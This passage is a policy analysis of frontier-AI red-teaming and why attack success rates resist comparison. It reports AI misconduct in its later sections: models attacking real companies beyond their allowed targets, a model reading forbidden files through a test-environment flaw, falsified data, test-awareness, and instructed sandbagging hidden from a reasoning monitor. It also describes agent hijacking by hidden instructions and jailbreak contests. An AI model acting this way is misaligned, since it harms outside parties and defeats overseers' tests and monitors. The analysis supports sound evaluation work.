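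Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Code leaves value judgements to developers and lets those judgements pass for technical decisions. Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a test of its abilities, nobody could tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks.

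Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 57 per cent if they are left out. OpenAI counts them as successes, which is the cautious choice because it is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to miss it. Another company could choose differently and appear to have a much safer model.

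The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring enough engineering support to find refusals that might artificially lower an estimate of a model's abilities, but it does not specify how to score the refusals that remain. OpenAI had to explain its scoring, but it did not have to identify it as a choice about whether overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities would be worse.

The problem in Martino Lena's second example is harder to fix with a scoring rule. The same system card reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much less reliable the monitoring had become, but people would still have to decide how much loss was tolerable. Under the Code, the developer makes and justifies that decision.

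The usual reply is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The drafters wanted to balance specific commitments against the need to update them quickly as the technology developed. Martino Lena largely accepts this. She thinks asking regulators for fixed safety standards is "overly optimistic" and that such standards may be the wrong target when models change so fast.

Her alternative is a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where developers cannot avoid such judgements. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and why. Officials could then see which companies were outliers and challenge them. The system would adapt to new attacks because it would prescribe only which decisions developers must explain, not what they must decide.

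The proposal would make results easier to interpret, but companies could still choose whichever scoring method suited them, as long as they disclosed it. Some of these choices could be standardised with little risk of the rules becoming obsolete. For instance, a rule that developers must report scores with refusals counted both ways would work for any model that can refuse. Martino Lena wants the Commission to add her list at the next revision of the Code, which could also set a few common rules for scoring.

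## How AI developers defined the test for themselves

The EU Code of Practice and the American state laws rely on developers to choose and justify their own tests. By the time these rules appeared, the leading companies had been red-teaming for several years and had begun to publish their procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described theirs between June 2024 and January 2025. All three have people explore a new model by hand, then turn some of what those people find into automated tests. But they distinguish red-teaming from ordinary evaluation in different ways, so two companies can make the same promise to red-team and do quite different work.

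### OpenAI's procedure, from experts to automated tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI works with outside testers. The company's staff first decide which risks to examine, based on early test results, past policy problems and how they expect people to use the model. Ideally, each area of testing starts from a question such as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", which is a simple threat model.

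OpenAI's staff make the first selection of areas to test, because they know the model best, and then look for people with the relevant expertise. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, hacking and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they included misinformation and bias. Outside experts can add to the list, but if the staff overlook a danger, there may be no specialist looking for it.

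The second step is to choose which version the testers get. Each has a drawback:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Its emerging abilities | Hard to use, and may not show everything the model can do |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses dangerous requests | Differs from what the public will get |
| Model with all its main safeguards | Whether filters around the model work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that follow release |
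| Released product | How everything works together | The public already has it |

The first row complicates any rule that testers must see a model "without safeguards". The phrase could mean a raw model, which has had no post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and may be too clumsy to help with a difficult task. It could also mean a capable assistant that the developer hasn't trained to refuse, which is a much better guide to what an attacker could get from the model. If a report mentions only missing safeguards, readers can't tell which kind was tested.

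OpenAI lets testers explore freely when it wants to discover new risks, and assigns them topics and threat models when it wants structured results. Some testers use the ordinary product, some write programs that query the model directly, and others use a platform that shows several replies side by side. They usually record the prompt, the reply, the type of problem and how serious they think it is, with their reasons.

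OpenAI's staff then compare the findings with company policy. If no policy covers an example, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. OpenAI can therefore decide that a reply is acceptable even if an outside expert reported it as harmful.

The last step is to make the findings repeatable. Testers of DALL-E 3 found ways to obtain misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones they used. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. The company could easily run this test on later versions. But because GPT-4 both wrote the additional prompts and judged the outcome, the test may have missed whatever GPT-4 was bad at recognising.

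Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Red-teaming is expensive, it can distress testers, and its findings go out of date when the model changes. Early access may give some testers a head start in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous, which is a problem for laws that depend on experts to test the most capable models.

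The procedure covers the target, the threat model and the testers well, but it sets no minimum number of hours and no pass mark. It lists details of testing that developers "might choose to disclose". Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs thresholds specified from outside, which NIST had declined to set four months earlier.

### How Anthropic and Microsoft drew the boundary

Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) five days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. The post uses "red teaming" and "adversarial testing" as synonyms. It refers to the commitments, but the work it describes had taken six months and so began well before them.

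A case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) describes how Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to test a model. The experts first described how someone might cause harm, what obstacles that person would face, and which tasks would show that a model could remove those obstacles. After Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak the model, they questioned it through an interface without the usual monitoring. Anthropic then used the experts' findings to build repeatable tests.

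Anthropic did not consider one alarming answer enough to show a national security risk, because an attacker would need precise, reliable help with many tasks. This was a much stricter standard for a finding than in its 2022 exercise, where crowdworkers could succeed with a single offensive reply. The two exercises took place a year apart, and both were called red-teaming.

In June 2024, Anthropic described four broad approaches to red-teaming: testing by specialists in a particular field, automated attacks by language models, testing with images and other media, and open-ended exercises for crowds or the public. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* explains that in the automated version, one model generates attacks and Anthropic uses the successful ones to train the target to resist them, and can then repeat the cycle. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming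 to be standardized* (2024) reports that the company thought public exercises offered more breadth than depth. *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming* (Moen, 2024) says the lack of common practice also made it hard to compare the safety of different systems.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The paper describes every attack or failure under five headings: the system, the person involved, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It recommends starting with the impact and working backwards, so that testers look for harm that could really happen instead of trying their favourite attacks.

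Red-teaming at Microsoft does not have to involve an attacker. In one exercise, testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot responded. In another, they asked an image generator for office scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team also found a conventional security hole in a video-processing service that used an outdated component. A traditional penetration test might have caught that hole too.

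One of the team's eight lessons is that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarking means running the same questions on many models to compare them, which other Microsoft teams do. The red team looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet, or that arise only in a particular product. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the secretary pictures, because a fixed prompt that testers run 50 times and score by hand looks very much like a small benchmark.

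Bullwinkel and colleagues advise against testing every model for every risk. For example, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test. They found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. They also found that language models could judge hate speech but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team needed experts. They leave open how companies should standardise their methods, and suggest that others borrow parts of Microsoft's scheme because complete frameworks are often too restrictive.

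### The Frontier Model Forum's two definitions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. That October, the Forum defined red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

The Frontier Model Forum illustrated its definition of red-teaming with Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4, DeepMind's automated attacks and Anthropic's biosecurity work. The definition had to be broad to cover all four.

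The Forum tried again in December 2024 with its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy separates red-teaming from benchmarks, which are standardised and repeatable, and from controlled trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. In red-teaming, unlike the other two, testers usually simulate a particular attacker. The Forum borrowed the wording of Executive Order 14110 but changed "an AI system" to "an AI model or system", which removed the order's mismatch between systems and models.

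In a companion paper on biology, the Frontier Model Forum applied the categories to 18 published sources and labelled only six as red-teaming. Of five model cards from 2024, it gave that label only to the one for OpenAI's o1. It classed the biology tests for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as benchmarks, and those for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as benchmarks and a controlled study. It classed RAND's study of biological attack planning, which has "Red-Team Study" in its title, as both red-teaming and a controlled study.

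The choice of definition therefore has legal consequences, even though neither of the Forum's definitions is binding. A long list of weapons questions could arguably count as adversarial testing for the EU AI Act under the 2023 wording, but under the 2024 wording it would be a benchmark, and the developer would still have to attack the model. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* adds that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", even though a tester can draw out a model's abilities without imitating an attacker.

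The Forum has also published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which draws on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. It later published papers on thresholds, reporting and third-party assessments. These publications have given companies a shared vocabulary, but the 2026 system cards suggest that the companies still report in different ways.

### Hacking tests in two 2026 system cards

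Hacking was the risk that most affected releases in 2026, so it is a good subject for comparison. On 1 September, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. They are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month and describes its tests in its system card and in announcements, including *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

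| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testers of the safeguards | Staff and outsiders | Staff, outsiders and automated attackers |
| Version | Mythos for underlying ability; Fable for what the public gets | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
| Ability | Strongest hacking ability of any model Anthropic had released | OpenAI's "Critical" rating |
| Safeguards | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity | Refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks; its predecessor refused 59% |
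| Effect on release | Wider blocking in Fable; Mythos for vetted users | Restricted access to advanced hacking functions; stricter limits for risky accounts |

The two safeguard results can't be used to rank the models because they measure different things. Anthropic reports the worst thing anyone found, while OpenAI reports how often its model refused a set of attacks. The 8.5 per cent of requests that Astra did not refuse might or might not include one that exposes a catastrophic weakness. Fable might resist every critical jailbreak and still be vulnerable to many minor ones.

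OpenAI's figure also comes close to what the Forum would call a benchmark, because the company ran the same set of jailbreaks on both models. But it also checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new automated red-teaming with its latest attacking models.

Anthropic's four-page summary doesn't state how many testers looked for jailbreaks or how many hours they spent. That they found no critical jailbreak is reassuring if several skilled teams searched for weeks, but much less so if they had a few days. Anthropic does explain which model version it used for each evaluation, which many earlier reports left unclear.

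In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, no developer had withheld a model because of what testers found. By 2026, tests did affect releases, and both companies were restricting access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. However, the main reason for the restrictions was what the models could do. Anthropic writes that it chose a wider safety margin because of Fable's increased abilities, even though it had found no critical jailbreak.

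Developers also rate biological risk on different scales, so a reader cannot assume that Anthropic's "CB-1" and OpenAI's "High" mark the same level of danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which it calls CB-1. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, which would be CB-2. It kept the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" for biological and chemical risk.

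Some of the exercises were small. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons examined the chemical risk for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, they found the model a useful aid but incapable of novel insights, and Anthropic kept its blocking and monitoring in place. Two people may be enough to notice an obvious danger, but a third person with a different background might have asked different questions.

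Developers and outsiders also disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, released on 9 June, described the model's hacking safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within days, a hacker announced a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. No US agency had published a definition that could settle the argument.

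### Rewriting documents for regulators

The new laws have changed what developers document. Anthropic now has two overlapping frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, while its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The September card includes reporting under both frameworks.

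The Code's influence shows in the part on manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored within the range for "Tier 2", Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive, because the test no longer distinguished well between strong models and because the targets were simulated people.

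Both objections are reasonable. A model that persuades a simulated voter may fail to persuade a real one. But the Code requires companies to set measurable tiers before they see any results, so that they cannot change the thresholds afterwards. Anthropic kept its threshold and questioned the measurement instead. If a developer can set aside a high score because the test was weak, it has less reason to build a strong test. The AI Office could ask for a better test, with human participants, before the next release.

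Under the compliance framework, Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. It uses their findings when it decides whether to launch a model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether companies had kept their first promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to assess the public documents of all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

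Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The two researchers disagreed this often even though they had developed the criteria together, so companies probably read their obligations differently too.

Companies earned 53 per cent of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, although Apple had signed the commitments a year after the first group. The average for red-teaming was lower, at 35 per cent. The three red-teaming questions were whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether it covered all the dangers the White House had listed.

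| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 33% | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

Seven companies had adequate evidence of internal red-teaming and eight had adequate evidence of external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for coverage. Amazon missed it because the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Adobe had tested its image generator internally but got no points because it did not make clear which risks it had covered.

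A company with a low score may still have done a lot of testing. Microsoft got one point out of three, despite having one of the industry's longest-running AI red teams. Its paper on red-teaming 100 products came out just after the cut-off, and might not have raised its score much because it mainly describes an internal team. Companies had never promised to publish evidence of their testing, except under the commitment on public reporting.

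IBM scored zero for red-teaming but earned the point for publishing the results of adversarial testing, even though the White House had never distinguished between the two kinds of testing. Google earned points for internal and external red-teaming but none for reporting what its adversarial tests had found.

The scores also cannot be used to measure what the commitments achieved, because some companies were already red-teaming in 2022. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. They suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted. They also cite an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, based on answers from six of the first seven companies, which found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information.

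Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them. They also ask how much red-teaming the White House wanted. They could not answer this from their own scoring, which gave a company with one suitable exercise the same point as a company with fifty.

Later assessments examine quality more closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for working hard to draw out its models' abilities. It also urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared five of Anthropic's system cards with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable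 the cards are, but not the models' safety.

### The tests that reached real companies

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins that happened during hacking tests in summer 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and judged the behaviour reckless.

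Earlier safety results had given little warning of the incidents. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in the company's automated assessment. Mythos 5 was among the models involved in the incidents. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", citing the incidents as the reason.

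OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. On 28 August it restarted a large training run with new requirements for the environments in which models learn. It also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

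That is a large improvement on a risk that OpenAI had just discovered through an accident. But a model can pass a test based on one accident and still cause a different one, so developers still need secure test environments despite the score. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

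None of the mandates had told developers how to prevent this, although the G7 code called for secure environments. A common safety procedure could have required testers to confirm before each run that the model had no route to the internet and that someone could stop it. Such a rule would not have required agreement on what counts as a successful attack.

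## Why red-team results are hard to compare

A regulator who wanted a single pass mark for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would probably choose the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the forbidden behaviour. If testers make 1,000 attempts and the judge counts 20 as successful, the rate is 2 per cent. But the same model can have very different rates depending on how many tries each attacker gets, which attacks they use and how often the judge is wrong.

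### How the number of tries changes the rate

Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent, a developer could truthfully report a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, or about 87 per cent after 200, all for the same model.

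The figure that matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot sometimes insults customers, the rate per attempt is a fair guide to how many people it will offend. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success and can keep trying, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

Real attacks do not all have the same chance of success. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. For five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent on a single try and 80 per cent after 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate after 25 tries would be almost 100 per cent. Repetition probably helped less than this because attacks succeeded often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

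A regulator cannot calculate the share of attacks that will work within 200 tries from their average success rate on one try. Suppose half of a set of attacks each have a 2 per cent chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is 1 per cent, and after 200 tries at each, about 49 per cent of the attacks will have worked at least once. If every attack had a 1 per cent chance, the average would be the same, but about 87 per cent would have worked. Testers therefore have to run the 200 tries.

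The formula can also give too low a figure, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Defences that resist a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. CAISI found that the success rate against one 2024 model rose from 11 to 81 per cent when British and American red-teamers designed new attacks for it.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300). The testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower rates. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

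Passing the 300-attempt test provides only limited reassurance. A model with a true attack success rate of 1 per cent could pass, and an attacker with 200 independent tries would have an 87 per cent chance of breaking it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the attacks the model will face, and that the judge misses no successes. The first assumption can fail when testers repeat themselves, as a few of Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022 by writing many variations on a template. A tester learns little more from three hundred versions of one failed trick than from the first. Real attackers concentrate on whatever seems to work, so they don't choose at random either.

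Red-teamers cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, however many attempts they make. A test can only confirm that a model has one, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods. They add that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt's format can alter a model's performance.

### How a faulty judge changes the rate

A person, or more often another AI model, has to judge whether each attack worked. Suppose the true success rate is 2 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of real successes but wrongly flags 3 per cent of failures. In 10,000 attempts there are 200 real successes, of which the judge catches 180. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 failures, for a total of 474 reported successes. The measured rate is therefore 4.7 per cent, more than double the true rate, and 62 per cent of the reported successes are false alarms.

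With this judge, a model that never complied with a harmful request would still score 3 per cent and fail a pass mark of 2 per cent. Halving the true rate from 2 to 1 per cent would lower the measured rate only from 4.7 to 3.9 per cent. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting 3 percentage points and dividing by 0.87, the difference between 90 and 3 per cent. But the correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model and every kind of attack.

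Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, examined errors by automated judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They attacked four openly available models with five common methods. People then reviewed 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. The researchers also gave four other automated judges an even mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection. On average, these judges did only slightly better than a coin toss.

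The sample makes automated judges look worse than they would on all of a model's output, because it leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a success rate is made up of the replies a judge flags, so mistakes among those replies matter most.

False alarms also become more likely with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of safe replies, as in the example, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model will produce at least one false alarm 95 per cent of the time. The researchers found that such errors especially inflated the measured success of one popular attack, which may try up to 10,000 variations of a request. They suggest waiting for several flagged replies before counting a request as successful, correcting for the share of false alarms, and testing with requests that are easier to judge. The last suggestion has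 a drawback for a regulator, since subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence but may be just as important.

Even when judges are perfectly consistent, results can be hard to compare because exercises define success differently. The people who labelled these replies counted one as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead asked whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. Useless instructions could therefore count as a successful attack under the first definition but not the second.

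### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Microsoft, sets out two conditions for using attack success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each estimate must be accurate. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial. No doctor would prefer one treatment to another because its two-year survival rate was higher than the other's three-year survival rate.

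AI researchers have published comparisons of attacks that were given different numbers of tries. In one study of Meta's Llama 2 model, a new attack had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful request for the new attack and picked the most promising, but generated a single reply for the old one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so readers cannot tell from the two rates which attack was better.

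Repeating a plain request many times can work nearly as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak, 50 times each and at a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83 per cent of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model reported 88 per cent for the best one. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the small gap casts doubt on how much the jailbreak added.

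The second condition, accuracy, can fail when the requests don't test what they are meant to test. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

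A comparison can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes with different models. In one calculation, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time about both. It misses more successful attacks on one model and raises more false alarms about the other, so their measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In an earlier jailbreaking study, the success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a judge that followed fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rate was 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

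Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define success and the attacker's resources precisely, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. They have to plan for this in advance, because they usually can't correct the results later without very detailed records. None of this applies to an exercise that only looks for examples of failure, because one genuine bypass is useful to a developer even if nobody knows how many attempts came before it.

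### One competition, three success rates

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, helped sponsor a public contest in March and April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' account, reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. There were 44 simulated scenarios, and participants tried to make the agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. These results yield three quite different rates:

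| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Successes as a share of all attempts |
| 12.7% | Average success rate, based on user sessions |
| 100% | Targeted behaviours that participants managed to produce, for every model |

All three measures are legitimate. The first is closest to the chance that a single attempt works, and the last shows what a large crowd can achieve with a month and $171,800 in prizes. These results would meet a 5 per cent pass mark on the first measure but not on the other two.

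The 12.7 per cent figure also combines two kinds of attack. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, while instructions hidden in material the agent would read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. A developer whose agent never reads outside material might reasonably care only about the 5.7 per cent figure.

An AI system first judged which attacks had worked, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had a financial reason to challenge a rejection but none to report an attack that had been wrongly accepted, so the count of successful attacks may be too high. OpenAI's o3 is also harder to compare with the other models because it joined late, which the organisers thought might have inflated its attack success rate.

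A later contest had similar results. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but far more succeeded against some than others. A rule that forbade any successful attack would have failed all 13 and hidden those differences.

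Averages also don't reflect how serious each successful attack is. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57 per cent ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. A developer could lower the average by blocking only the harmless emails, which would leave the agent just as dangerous.

Even a single developer's report can contain figures that look contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists 99.79 per cent of hidden-instruction attacks in the company's own automated tests. On a set of attacks from Gray Swan, attackers' estimated success rate within 15 attempts is 8.5 per cent. The tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so a reader cannot convert one figure into the other. Both show an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate on the Gray Swan test was 27 per cent.

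Some comparisons put older models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models designed to break its earlier models, so the company expected those models to do worse. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

### When a refusal counts as a success

When OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities, it counts refusals as successes in case the model knew the answer. The choice affected Astra's results on four tests of practical biology:

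| Test | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Only the tacit knowledge test, about things people usually learn by working in a laboratory, has a result that can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how refusals are scored. It has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is also above the threshold.

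Under this cautious scoring, training a model to refuse more often makes it look more capable. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes some of Astra's large gains mostly to safety training. An official who compared only the adjusted scores of successive models might think that biological ability had jumped.

A better solution is to test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its highest biological threshold. However, the two versions can differ in more than whether they refuse. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the version without refusal training scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, so it did not have to decide which version gave the more accurate result.

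### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model detects signs of a test. It might behave well because its work appears to be graded, or recklessly because it treats its surroundings as simulated, as happened when Anthropic's models attacked real companies during hacking tests.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the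 short testing period.

OpenAI tried to separate better behaviour from suspicion of being tested by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. The model Astra received 53 per cent fewer serious warnings than its predecessor. When the company removed the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Voiced suspicion therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, though a model could still suspect a test without writing it down.

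Tests can also exaggerate the danger a model poses. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and occasionally spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test made it look more dangerous than it was. UK AISI could not yet tell whether this had happened and was running further experiments.

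Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be worse for a regulator. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged, which makes a score just below a danger threshold hard to trust.

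### What a regulator could write as a threshold

A rule that every model must have an attack success rate below 1 per cent would not work today, because developers could meet it by using weaker attacks, fewer tries or a more lenient judge. A regulator also could not treat a pass as proof of safety. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too new for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and the problems with judges and with models that may detect they are being tested persist.

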